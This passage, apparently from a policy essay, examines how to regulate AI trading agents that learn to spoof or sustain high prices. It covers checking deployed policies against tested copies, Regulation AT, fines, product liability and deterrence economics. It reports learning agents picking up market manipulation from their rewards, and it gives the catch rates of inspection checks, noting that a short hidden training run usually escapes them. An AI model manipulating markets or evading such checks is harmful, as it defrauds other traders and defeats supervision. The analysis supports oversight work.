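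Chance also affects the policy an agent learns. Tran and Yu's pricing agents learned to sustain high prices by punishment in some training runs but not in others, even though the reward code and the rival were the same.

A supervisor can still find a bad design by reading the code. If the reward includes a contract that pays the day's average price, she knows to test for benchmark manipulation. She can also spot a penalty that the agent gets back when it cancels an order.

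### Connecting the tested agent to the live one

A fingerprint is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. One common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code, and changing a single number in the policy produces a different code. The laboratory would record the fingerprint of the copy it tested, and an inspector would compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the firm's trading servers.

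The inspector should check the code on every server. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital installed new code on its order-routing system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody noticed (SiliconANGLE, 2013). Comparing fingerprints of the code on all eight would have revealed the mismatch, but checking one server at random would have missed it seven times out of eight.

Even if the file matches, the firm may be trading with a different one. The supervisor could check this by replaying live decisions. The firm would log what the agent observed before each action, along with any random numbers it used. The supervisor would feed a sample of these observations to the tested copy and compare the copy's actions with the exchange's order records. If a different policy made 1% of the decisions and always acted differently from the tested copy, a random sample of 300 decisions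 would contain at least one mismatch 95% of the time.

A firm could falsify the logged observations, but the exchange can confirm the prices and order sizes in them. Replaying those observations works poorly for language models that a developer hosts, since the same request often produces different answers.

The supervisor could check training logs in a similar way. Suppose the firm saves 101 snapshots of the policy, which divide the training run into 100 intervals. She picks three intervals at random, reruns each from its first snapshot using the logged market data and random numbers, and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot. She would need to use the same type of chip as the firm or allow for small differences, because chips can round numbers differently.

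If the firm had falsified half the training intervals, the supervisor would catch it about 88% of the time, but only 3% of the time if it had falsified just one. The check would therefore usually catch a firm that trained mostly in an undeclared market, but usually miss one that hid a short session. The last snapshot must also match the fingerprint of the deployed policy, because otherwise the logs may describe an agent that never traded.

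### Who should do the checking

Self-certification requires almost no resources from a supervisor. An executive signs a statement that the firm complied, which gives the supervisor a named person to question if the statement is false. But an executive can sign even if the firm's review was poor. The SEC found failures in both Knight Capital's review of its own controls and its chief executive's certification.

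An independent auditor can interview engineers and look for training runs or failed tests that the firm left out of its report. The firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. An authority can reduce this problem by approving the auditor. The SEC required Knight to hire an independent consultant, but only after the firm suffered enormous losses.

If the supervisor tests a submitted copy of the agent, she measures its conduct directly and doesn't need its reward code. Trading Technologies, which sells trading software, told the CFTC in 2016 that testing rules should focus on what a system does rather than on its source code. A test would not reveal whether the firm had trained the agent as it claimed, so the supervisor would need other evidence to check compliance with a duty on training.

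An authority can check everything in the table through inspection on demand, but it can inspect only a small share of agents. The threat of inspection still gives every firm a reason to keep its records in order, provided the law requires it to create them.

These methods would work best together. The firm would certify every version, and a laboratory would test a submitted copy before first use and after each material change. Inspectors would visit at random to check fingerprints, replay decisions and rerun parts of the training. Independent audits would be most useful for firms that had failed one of these checks.

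### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

The closest precedent for inspecting the design of trading software is a rule that the CFTC never adopted. In December 2015 its commissioners unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Automated trading firms would have had to register, use prescribed risk controls and keep a repository of their source code that recorded who changed the code, when and why. The CFTC could then have inspected the code under its general rule on business records, without a subpoena.

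The proposal and its later revision drew 100 comment letters. FIA called source code the "lifeblood" of proprietary trading firms and said the firms could not trust the CFTC to keep it safe, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2017). Other critics said the agency's staff would not understand the code, or that code alone could not explain why a program traded as it did. Better Markets, an advocacy group, replied that without the code, regulators faced the "impossible task" of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data.

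The CFTC's revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), made several concessions. It added a volume threshold that would have limited the duties to about 120 firms. They would have had to keep their code, change records and activity logs for five years. The CFTC could have obtained these records only through a subpoena or "special call" approved by the commissioners.

A subpoena and a special call both needed a vote, so neither was much faster than the other. The main difference was that the owner of the code could challenge a subpoena but not a special call. Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice*, argued that the special call denied owners due process. The rule would not have stopped staff who obtained code for market oversight from sharing it with enforcement staff.

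Giancarlo also doubted that the code would be secure, since hackers had recently breached other financial agencies. He wanted the rule to restrict reviews to the owner's premises or to computers without an internet connection. The CFTC's explanatory notes mentioned both options, but the rule required neither. According to FIA (2016), the agency's chairman, Timothy Massad, answered that the CFTC would be looking at records, not taking property, and that the trader could still trade.

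On 25 June 2020, the CFTC voted three to two to withdraw Regulation AT, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected requiring more classes of trading firm to register, setting detailed rules on risk controls, and demanding source code without a subpoena. Chairman Heath Tarbert said the proposal would have locked firms into a list of controls from 2015. Commissioner Rostin Behnam voted against withdrawal, objecting that disliking a few ideas was no reason to discard the rest.

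The CFTC can still subpoena source code, usually as part of an enforcement investigation. Subpoenas are therefore poorly suited to checking compliance with a design duty, which a firm owes before anyone suspects an offence. A new proposal would have a better chance of being adopted if it gave firms a quick way to challenge a request and required inspectors to work on the firm's premises.

Regulation AT, which the CFTC did not adopt, would have suited learning agents badly. Its definition of source code included the parameters used to carry out trading, which would probably cover a neural network's learned weights. The definition less clearly covered the reward function or the simulator, since neither is used in live trading. Firms would also have had to keep change records and logs only if they already produced them in the ordinary course of business, so a firm that kept no training logs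 would have had none to hand over.

The revised proposal also let a firm rely on a supplier's certificate if the supplier's software prevented it from meeting a testing requirement, provided that the firm checked the certificate's accuracy and obtained a new one after each material change. But the firm remained responsible for producing the supplier's code on request. Giancarlo called the arrangement infeasible because suppliers had already said they would refuse to hand it over. A broker that rents a language model would have the same difficulty with the model's developer.

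### Fines for weak testing and controls

Authorities have fined firms for poor controls without proving that anyone meant to manipulate a market. The best-known case is Knight, which had left an unused function in its order router. A code change in 2005 had made that function defective. On 1 August 2012, the one server that had not received Knight's latest code activated the function. The router sent about 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

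The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, less than 3% of that loss. Knight had no second technician to review the installation, had not retested the unused function, and had no control to halt the system when it malfunctioned, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets meant to sell $58 million of shares but made a typing error and created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm, according to the FCA. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Better Regulation notes that the trader had been able to override the pop-up warnings.

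The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a fine of £27,766,200, after a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another of £33,880,000, partly for breaching a rule that requires effective systems and risk controls for algorithmic trading. This was that authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it. The firm's controls had been deficient since April 2018, four years before the error.

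Two prominent cases concern alleged manipulation rather than deficient testing. In July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the trading firm Jane Street of manipulating a bank share index, which the firm denies. In 2026 SEBI took action against a unit of JPMorgan over trading in a new closing auction, and that investigation continues. Chakraborty and Bhatia describe both cases in *Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud*.

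The Knight and Citigroup fines are useful precedents for a design duty because the authorities did not need to prove intent. But both failures produced huge, obvious unwanted trades. An agent that makes $16 at a time by spoofing would look modestly profitable in its firm's accounts, so a supervisor who waited for a visible accident would probably never examine it.

The FCA also fined Citigroup Global Markets £12.6 million for a less visible failure, gaps in its surveillance for market abuse. It could similarly fine a firm for failing to test an agent adversarially, but the law would first have to require the test.

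### Staff, secrecy and borders

Inspecting every version of every agent would take far more staff than most authorities could spare. Suppose 120 firms, the CFTC's estimate for Regulation AT, each run five agents and retrain them monthly. That makes 7,200 versions a year. If a full inspection takes 20 working days and an inspector works 220 days a year, the authority would need about 650 inspectors.

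If the supervisor inspected 5% of versions at random, it would need 33 inspectors. A firm with 60 versions a year would have a 95% chance of at least one inspection, although any single bad version would have only a 5% chance of being inspected. Chakraborty and Bhatia report that SEBI has expanded its team of engineers and analysts from about 20 to more than 200 in five years, so a large authority could probably find 33 inspectors, but a small one would have to share them with neighbouring authorities.

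Supervisors also use AI. In the JPMorgan case, an alert from SEBI's AI tools was one reason for the action, which began six days after the regulator's systems flagged the trading. The FCA is considering AI agents that would help staff review cases, while specialists would still make the difficult judgments, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies use AI to monitor exposures and communication.

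These tools can help an authority decide which firm to inspect first, but they can't establish how the firm trained its agent. Supervisors also need people who can judge the results. Verena Ross, then chair of ESMA, said in April that national and EU authorities needed to "up our game" on AI (CNA, *Europe’s markets watchdog warns cyber threats are growing*).

Both the firm and the laboratory have secrets to protect during a test. Somebody who stole the firm's trained policy could run it at once, or study it to learn how to trade against it. The laboratory has to keep its test opponents secret. One solution would be to run the test on a sealed computer with no network connection, then erase everything except the results and the policy's fingerprint, from which nobody can reconstruct the policy.

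Inspection is harder when a firm operates across borders. A firm might train an agent in New York, run it on servers in London and trade in Frankfurt, so that no single authority could easily see the training logs, the deployed file and the orders. *Statement Of CFTC Commissioner Johnson* (Johnson, 2025) reports that American, British and European regulators at a roundtable in July 2025 supported better visibility into firms' AI, monitoring after deployment and scenario-based tests.

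The European Commission has proposed giving ESMA more power over important cross-border market players, though some member states oppose the plan. The EU's anti-money laundering authority is working with other supervisors on a principle of "report once, use many times", according to Cyprus Mail's *EU anti-money laundering authority explores wider use of AI to strengthen supervision* (2026). Market supervisors could apply the same principle to trading agents. One authority would test the agent and share the results and the file's fingerprint, and the others would check that the same file was trading in their markets. American and European law define manipulation differently, so the shared results would have to describe each suspicious order rather than only give a pass or fail.

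## Judging a design after harm

A supervisor who checks an agent against written rules can find only breaches of those rules. Under product liability law, a court can find a design defective even if it broke no rule, by comparing it with a safer design that the maker could have adopted. Courts developed this comparison for machines, cars and drugs. It would also work for a trading agent, but a trader who sued for her losses would face several legal obstacles.

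### Two tests for a defective design

State courts make most American product law, and many of them draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, published this summary of the law in 1998. Under section 2(b), which FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* reproduces, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe".

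Suppose a company sells a saw without a guard that would have cost $5 to add. One saw in 10,000 causes a $200,000 injury that the guard would have prevented. The guard would save an average of $20 in injury costs per saw, so the design is probably defective. If the guard also made the saw useless for half its jobs, the court would count that lost utility against the guard too.

The law-journal commentary *Restatement Third, Torts* says that this weighing of risk against utility comes from negligence law and that most courts use it. The claimant usually has to show that a safer design was available when the maker sold the product. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that this design need not have been on the market if an expert testifies that the maker could reasonably have adopted it. A court may excuse the claimant from naming an alternative if the product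 is extremely dangerous and has almost no use.

Under the older consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that critics call the test vague and easy for juries to misuse, and that about half the states have dropped or restricted it. The Restatement treats expectations as only one factor. Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the Restatement, defend that choice in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* and accept expectations as a separate test only where a product malfunctions.

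A trader harmed by spoofing would struggle to meet the consumer expectations test, because she bought nothing from the firm and ordinary people have no settled expectations about learned policies. She could argue that everyone expects trading software to obey the law, so a spoof is a malfunction. But a spoofing agent does what its reward made profitable, so its behavior is not much like a malfunction such as brake failure.

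### The steps of a claim

Suppose the claimant's program in the first spoofing example read the false bids and bought the spoofer's 400 shares at $10.06. The price fell back to $10.00 and she lost $24. She would have to take four steps to use the alternative-design test.

1. **Identify the alternative.** "An agent that doesn't spoof" describes a result, not a design. She could name the same agent with a detector that makes suspicious actions less likely, or one that cannot post resting orders.
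2. **Show that it was feasible.** Byrd published his guided agents in 2022, so a firm that deployed an agent later could hardly say that nobody knew the method. But her expert would also have to show that it works on this firm's agent and in a real order book.
3. **Show that it would have avoided the loss.** The expert would run both agents many times from the situation before the spoof and compare what other traders lose. A lower detector score would not be enough.
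4. **Weigh the cost.** She would compare the harm avoided with the lawful profit and other benefits that the firm would have given up.

### The calculation on Byrd's figures

Byrd's results allow a worked example of the last two steps. His table gives average dollars per trader per simulated day and lists the fast trader nearest the exchange separately from the other nine, so the totals below multiply each average by the number of traders.

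| Group | Number | Each, unconstrained agent | Total | Each, reranked agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1 | $61,764 | $61,764 | $21,871 | $21,871 |
| Fast traders | 9 | −$756,587 | −$6,809,283 | −$83,964 | −$755,676 |
| Fastest trader | 1 | −$214,718 | −$214,718 | −$12,070 | −$12,070 |
| Value traders | 500 | $3,413 | $1,706,500 | $227 | $113,500 |
| Random traders | 500 | $10,510 | $5,255,000 | $1,263 | $631,500 |
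| Everyone | 1,011 | | −$737 | | −$875 |

Each set of totals adds up to almost zero, as it should when one trader's gain is another's loss. This confirms that the losses are per trader.

Reranking would cost the firm $39,893 a day ($61,764 − $21,871) and save the ten fast traders $6,256,255 a day ($7,024,001 − $767,746), or about $157 for each dollar the firm gave up. Mistaking the averages for group totals would give a saving of $875,271, or only $22 per dollar.

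The unconstrained agent in this table bid for 2,500 shares at a time. Comparing the reranked agent with unconstrained agents at all six order sizes that Byrd tested gives between $24 and $157 per dollar. That range is too wide for the exact ratio to be informative, but the alternative looks cheap at every size.

The detector looks even cheaper if the court ignores profits from spoofing, and it has good reason to, since a firm has no right to them. The cost would then be the expense of running the detector plus any lawful profit the agent lost to false alarms.

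The firm's best reply is that the simulated spoof, unlike an injury from a saw, mostly moved money from some traders to others. The thousand slower traders gained $6,961,500 a day alongside the unconstrained agent and $745,000 alongside the reranked one. If the court counted gains and losses for everyone except the agent, switching to the reranked agent would save them only about $39,800 a day in total, almost exactly what the firm would lose. A court would probably still count only the victims' losses, because a windfall to strangers doesn't compensate the person who lost the money. The simulation also leaves out the wider harm that traders who can't trust the order book may quote less or demand wider spreads.

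A firm that had installed reranking could face the same claim. Byrd's restricted agent, which could not post resting orders, earned $405 a day while the fast traders lost a combined $13,861. Compared with reranking, the restricted agent would save the fast traders another $753,885 and cost the firm $21,466, or about $35 saved for each dollar the firm gave up. The firm could answer that an agent without resting orders can't make markets, so it is a different product, and that a design is not defective merely because a different product is safer.

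These sums don't prove that a real trader lost money, or how much. The simulated fast traders never gave up, and their total loss depends on how many the experimenter put in the market. The comparison is evidence that a safer design is possible, but the claimant would still need to connect her own loss to the agent.

### Obstacles in American law

Product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. A firm that builds an agent and runs it on its own servers never sells it, so there is no time of sale at which to judge the design. A vendor of trading software is a more natural defendant, but customers often use such software over the internet. McCarty (2026) notes in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* that software supplied that way has typically been less exposed to liability than products.

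A claimant could instead sue for negligence, which doesn't require a product. But in both negligence and product liability cases, American courts generally refuse to award damages for financial loss unless it follows from personal injury or property damage. One reason is that a single mistake could otherwise produce an unlimited number of claims. For example, a false bid that moves a price by six cents affects everyone who trades at that price.

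The securities and commodities statutes allow people to recover trading losses, but the claimant must prove manipulation, not just a poor design. Traders came closer to a design claim when they sued the Chicago Board Options Exchange over a volatility index that others had been able to manipulate, alleging negligent design and oversight. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, according to Mealey's, *Traders’ Exchange Act, CEA Claims Against Options Exchange Do Not Pass Muster* (2022). The ruling made such suits against futures exchanges harder under the Commodity Exchange Act, which requires proof of bad faith, according to Reed Smith (2022). That protection is for exchanges and similar bodies, so the case does not settle how a court would treat a trading firm.

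Causation is hard to prove even when the spoofing is beyond doubt. In *Gamma Traders*, a 2022 case about precious metals, the claimants argued that they had made thousands of trades while the defendants spoofed thousands of times, and had traded on nine of the same days. Katten's *Second Circuit Rejects Probabilistic Pleading to Allege Actual Damage in Spoofing Cases* (2022) reports that the court rejected both arguments, despite government investigations and criminal convictions. The claimants had not shown that they traded soon enough after a spoof for the price still to be false.

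The court's caution makes sense, because spoofing also benefits some traders. Someone who already held shares and sold at $10.06 gained six cents a share. In Byrd's simulation, the fastest trader made an average of $63,851 a day alongside an agent that bid for 750 shares at a time, compared with about $2,000 alongside Byrd's honest policy. So a trader isn't a victim of spoofing just because they read the order book.

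Order books usually don't show who placed each order, so some traders sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the exchange to identify the other side of their trades. Katten points out that courts have not settled whether claimants may do this before showing they have a plausible case.

Companies that sell their own shares have had more success, partly because they know exactly when they sold. Northwest Biotherapeutics, a drug developer, accused seven firms of using false sell orders to push its share price down. A court dismissed its first complaint solely because the company had not adequately alleged that those orders caused its losses, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). In March 2025 the judge let an amended complaint proceed for only some of the losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities, Virtu Must Face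 Biotech Stock Spoof Suit* (2025). One defendant had moved to settle by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwest Bio Settles With Canaccord in Stock Manipulation Suit* (2026).

In *Phunware, Inc. v. UBS Securities LLC*, Ho (2025) let a software company's similar claim proceed on particular incidents of alleged spoofing but found the claim of a long-term price decline "too conclusory", according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Must Fight Trump 2020 Campaign App Maker’s Spoofing Lawsuit* (2025). Law360's *Quantum BioPharma Ltd. v. CIBC World Markets, Inc et al* reports that in March 2026 another New York judge let most of a drug company's suit against the brokerage arms of two Canadian banks proceed, finding that it had plausibly alleged recklessness.

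These rulings decide only whether a complaint may go ahead, so none establishes that spoofing occurred. They suggest that courts will accept losses tied to identified orders and times. A claimant who blames the agent's design would also have to show that an agent with the alternative design would not have sent those orders.

### What the EU Product Liability Directive covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), appears to cover a deployer that builds its own agent. It counts software as a product, however the supplier delivers it, and its definition of "manufacturer" includes a business that develops a product for its own use. The rules apply once that business first uses the product commercially. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective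 products* (2024), the Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

It does not cover trading losses as such, because Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
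- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally

Recital 24 of the Directive states that purely economic loss should not by itself trigger liability, but the Directive does cover financial losses that result from the types of damage it lists. A retail customer could recover the cost of restoring personal files that her trading software destroyed, but not the money the software lost by buying at false prices. Only natural persons can claim, so a trading firm could not sue even for the listed damage.

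The Directive is still a useful model for agents that learn. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the modified system counts as a product put into service on the date of the change. Under such a rule, a firm could not argue that an agent which learned to spoof last month is the same product it installed years ago.

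### The American bill

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the US Senate. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee the same day, according to wtfvote.us's page on it. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's page still listed the bill's status as "introduced". It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

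The bill would suit trading agents better than the EU Directive in one respect, because its definition of harm includes financial injury. It also defines design to include the choice of training data, training, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors". That definition is probably broad enough to cover a reward function and a simulated market.

The bill's drafting leaves two gaps. It defines "developer" to include someone who builds a system for personal or commercial use, but its alternative-design test applies "at the time of sale or distribution", and an in-house agent is never sold or distributed. The bill also gives the right to sue only to individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general, so a trading firm that lost money to a spoofing agent might have no claim of its own, although the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses.

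A broker that rents a language model would usually escape liability if it used the model as the developer intended. A court could still hold the broker liable in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

### Borrowing the test for regulation

A legislature could let market supervisors use product law's comparison with alternative designs. It might require a firm to adopt any reasonable alternative design that would substantially reduce manipulation. A supervisor could enforce that duty without proving that anything was sold, that anyone was injured or who lost what. Courts could also use the comparison to decide whether a firm was negligent, but private claimants would still face the bar on purely economic loss.

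The comparative duty would cover designs that a fixed rule misses. If a rule limits false-looking bids to 1,000 shares, an agent that spoofs with 900 complies, but the supervisor could still ask why the firm had not trained the agent with a detector. The standard would also rise as safer designs appeared, without a new rule each time.

The drawback is that engineers can't be sure in advance that they have complied. The supervisor could reduce this uncertainty by publishing reference designs each year and presuming that firms that use them have met the duty. Under the stricter US Senate bill, breaking a written safety rule would make a product defective, while obeying it would count in the maker's favour without guaranteeing a defence.

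#### Who knows the state of the art

Trading firms keep their designs secret, so a court may see only what academics have published. The firm with the safest agent also has a reason not to publish its method, because doing so could raise the standard it must meet.

A supervisor sees more designs through inspections, but it could not fairly condemn a firm by comparing its design with a rival's code that the firm had no chance to examine. The independent laboratory that runs adversarial tests could instead build its own reference agents and publish their designs, profits and violation rates. These agents would probably be less advanced than the best private ones, but that is acceptable for judging whether a firm was careless, because a firm can't copy a design it can't see.

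Under the EU Directive, similarly, a maker can defend itself by proving that the most advanced accessible knowledge would not have revealed the defect. Its own ignorance is not a defence. If the claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A trading law could adopt the same procedure.

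#### The danger of hindsight

After a spoof, everybody knows which abuse the firm should have tested for. A well-known formula from American negligence law shows why this matters. A precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a detector costs $2,000 a day and would prevent the $6,256,255 daily loss in the simulation if the agent turned out to spoof. If the chance of that looked like one in 1,000 beforehand, the expected saving was $6,256 a day and the firm should have installed the detector. If it looked like one in 10,000, the expected saving was $626 and leaving the detector out was reasonable. The answer changes at about one in 3,100, and nobody can estimate P that precisely. A judge who already knows that the agent spoofed will tend to put it too high.

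An expert can also find an alternative design by luck. If she retrains the firm's agent 20 times, one version may avoid the spoof for no reason the firm could have known. To count as a better design, the alternative should cause less harm across many training runs and situations, not only in the situation that led to the case. The expert could also choose the alternative using the firm's records up to the date of deployment, before seeing the incident.

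A firm that repairs its agent after an incident gives claimants a safer design to cite as evidence that the earlier one was defective. If courts treated the repair as proof of a defect, firms would have a reason to delay it. Under the EU Directive, a later update does not by itself make the earlier version defective, and a duty on firms to constrain trading agents would need the same protection.

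## Duties on design compared with liability for results

A legislator who wants less spoofing by AI trading agents can make firms pay when an agent spoofs, require them to take precautions before it trades, or do both. Economists have compared these approaches since the 1980s, mainly for accidents such as fires and product injuries. The comparison applies fairly well to learning agents, because spoofing that an agent learns by itself is more like an accident than a planned fraud.

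### Shavell's four criteria

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that whether liability or regulation works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Differences in what firms and supervisors know are mostly a reason to prefer liability to design duties. A firm knows its own reward function and simulator far better than a supervisor does, so it can choose the cheapest effective precaution if it expects to pay for the harm. But it may not know what its agent has learned until it runs an adversarial test, and it has little reason to run one if it expects its liability to be small. When two firms' agents might be colluding, the exchange is better informed than either firm because it sees both firms' orders.

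Whether a firm can pay for the harm it causes depends on the type of harm. Almost any firm could repay the $24 that the first spoofer gained over an honest sale. A malfunctioning agent can cost far more, as Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million showed. Yadav (2016) argues in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* that errors now spread so quickly between connected exchanges that a small firm can cause losses far beyond its means. If a firm with $20 million in assets causes $100 million of harm, other people bear at least $80 million of it, and the threat of a judgment larger than its assets gives the firm no further reason to be careful.

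Victims are unlikely to sue, which favours regulation over liability. A spoofing victim may lose only a few dollars, usually can't see who posted the false bids, and has to show that she traded while the price was still false. Public enforcement has also been slow. In October 2014, the SEC settled its first case against an algorithmic trader under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud. Yadav notes that the conduct dated from 2009.

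Liability is normally cheaper to administer than a testing regime, because courts act only after harm, while testers examine every agent. The difference is smaller in trading, where investigators may have to reconstruct an entire market. American regulators first attributed the flash crash of May 2010 to a mutual fund's sale of 75,000 futures contracts. In 2015 the authorities instead pointed to spoofing by the trader Navinder Sarao, and researchers still dispute his role.

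Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Regulators know too little to set exactly the right precautions, and under liability alone, firms take too few precautions if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

### The deterrence calculation

Let G be a firm's yearly gain from an abuse, p the chance that somebody detects and proves it, and F the sanction. If the firm cares only about money, liability deters it only if

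pF > G

If an agent spoofs 100 times a day for 250 days and gains $24 each time, the total gain, G, is $600,000. If the probability of a sanction, p, is 5%, the sanction would have to exceed $12 million to deter the firm. A fine of twice the gain, or $1.2 million, has an expected cost of only $60,000. If the firm has $5 million in assets, no fine is large enough, because its expected loss cannot exceed 5% of those assets, or $250,000.

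This calculation assumes that the firm decides whether to spoof. A firm with a learning agent may decide only how much to spend on preventing it. Suppose it has a 10% chance of ending up with a spoofing agent in a given year, and testing for $200,000 a year would reduce this to 1%. Testing is worth the money to the firm only if

0.09 × (pF − $600,000) > $200,000

The expected sanction, pF, must therefore exceed about $2.8 million. At a detection rate of 5%, F must be above $56 million, nearly five times what it takes to deter a deliberate spoofer. If the law punishes only intentional spoofing, F may be zero for a firm that did not know its agent was spoofing. Testing would then cost the firm $200,000 plus the $54,000 it could expect to earn from spoofing.

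A design duty adds a sanction S for failing to test, which a supervisor can impose even if nobody ever detects a spoof. Let r be the chance that she discovers the failure. The firm will test if

rS > $200,000 + 0.09 × ($600,000 − pF)

If the $1.2 million fine for spoofing stays in place, the right side of the inequality is $248,600. At the 5% inspection rate suggested earlier, a firm that tested none of its 60 versions a year would have about a 95% chance of being caught (r), so the penalty S needs to be only about $262,000. A firm that skipped just a few tests would be harder to catch.

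If 100 such firms each spend $200,000 a year to comply with the duty, the total is $20 million, and firms that would never have had a spoofing agent pay about $18 million of it. The testing prevents nine spoofing agents, at a cost of $2.2 million each. The duty is worth its cost if each of those agents would have caused more than $2.2 million of harm in a year. Byrd's unconstrained agent caused more than that in a single day, though only in a simulator.

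The result also depends on how often untested agents learn to spoof. If only 1% of firms would have a spoofing agent without testing, and 0.1% with it, preventing each one would cost $22 million. Nobody has measured this rate on a real exchange. Until somebody does, a legislator has good reason to require expensive tests only for agents that learn their own strategies and can post and cancel orders, and to exempt models that only forecast prices.

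### Yadav on intent, negligence and strict liability

Yadav finds that none of the three usual legal standards suits automated markets. She thinks intent is easy to prove when a programmer has written a familiar kind of manipulation into an algorithm, because the orders leave a record and the code shows their purpose. Intent is much harder to prove when an algorithm disrupts the market while pursuing a lawful strategy. For example, a market-making program might send and cancel huge numbers of orders to find good prices cheaply, even though this slows everyone else down. Authorities then punish the obvious cases, which gives firms a reason to switch to less familiar methods. The case she considers easy also becomes difficult when an agent learns to spoof, since its code may contain nothing about spoofing.

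Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Yadav argues that high-speed algorithms will make mistakes even when firms are careful, because programmers have to predict markets. She cites a count of 18,520 sudden price spikes and crashes between 2006 and 2011, each lasting around a second and a half. A lenient negligence standard would leave much of this harm unpunished, while a strict one would produce more offenders than regulators could pursue. A strict standard might also lead firms to take bigger risks to recover the cost of their precautions.

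Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm even if it was careful. Yadav compares a trading firm with a toy maker that expects 5% of its toys to be defective. The toy maker can set money aside for claims, but the trading firm can't predict when an error will start a crash or how far it will spread. If even a cautious strategy could bankrupt the firm, it may as well choose a riskier, more profitable one.

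Her objection to strict liability is more convincing for crashes than for spoofing. Small, frequent spoofs are much like defective toys, because a firm that knows roughly how often its agent spoofs can set money aside for the claims. But the firm would first have to measure that rate, which requires the kind of testing that a design duty would demand.

Yadav would make exchanges strictly liable for whatever a trader can't pay. If a trader caused $100 million in harm and could pay only $20 million, the exchange would pay the other $80 million. She argues that exchanges can watch trading closely and halt it, but are reluctant to discipline the firms that pay their fees. Exchanges would also contribute to a shared market disruption fund. Injured investors could claim from the fund instead of pursuing the trader themselves, and the fund would then try to recover the money from the trader. She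 accepts that exchanges would raise their fees. Exchanges would also have a financial reason to demand adversarial tests, and they have no such reason now.

### Liability based on harm

Azzutti's unfinished draft, *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime*, proposes defining manipulation by its harm to the market instead of by intent. The European definition already leaves out intent, but he argues that prosecutors still have to prove a mental state to treat manipulation as a crime. He also suggests seeking better liability rules, giving ESMA more supervisory power, and considering "bounty hunters", private organisations that would help enforce the law. If these organisations raised the detection rate from 5% to 10%, the sanction needed to deter the deliberate spoofer would fall from $12 million to $6 million.

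The draft outlines these reforms but does not work them out. A harm test removes the need to prove intent but still requires proof that the agent's orders caused the harm. *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* warns that causation, as well as intent, may stop working as a legal concept when an agent is autonomous and opaque. Like the measure of profit from one's own price impact, a harm test could also make an honest market maker liable and let a spoofer escape liability if the spoof fooled nobody.

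Byrd's case for mandatory good practice starts from the same gap in the law. If a firm faces no penalty for inadvertent spoofing, liability gives it no reason to act, but a duty to install detectors does. His best-faith standard is cheaper for firms than strict liability, but a trader who lost money despite the firm's efforts would get no compensation under it.

### The industry's case for monitoring outputs

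FMSB, whose members include banks and dealers that use these systems, sees no clear need at present for a separate regulatory framework for AI. In its February 2026 review, it argues that risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task rather than the technique. For example, a complicated model that estimates trading volume may be harmless, while a simple one that decides where to send orders can do damage very quickly.

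The review also predicts practical limits to explaining how complex models work internally. It recommends that firms concentrate on checking outputs and on controls independent of the model. For example, a firm may be unable to say why a model forecast a certain price, but it can compare the forecast with the actual price afterwards. Validation should establish at least that the model gives the same output under the same conditions.

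This approach works well for forecasts because the firm eventually learns the right answer. It works less well for spoofing, because orders alone may not distinguish a spoofer from an honest market maker. Rerunning the market with the large bid hidden could distinguish them, but that goes well beyond ordinary output monitoring.

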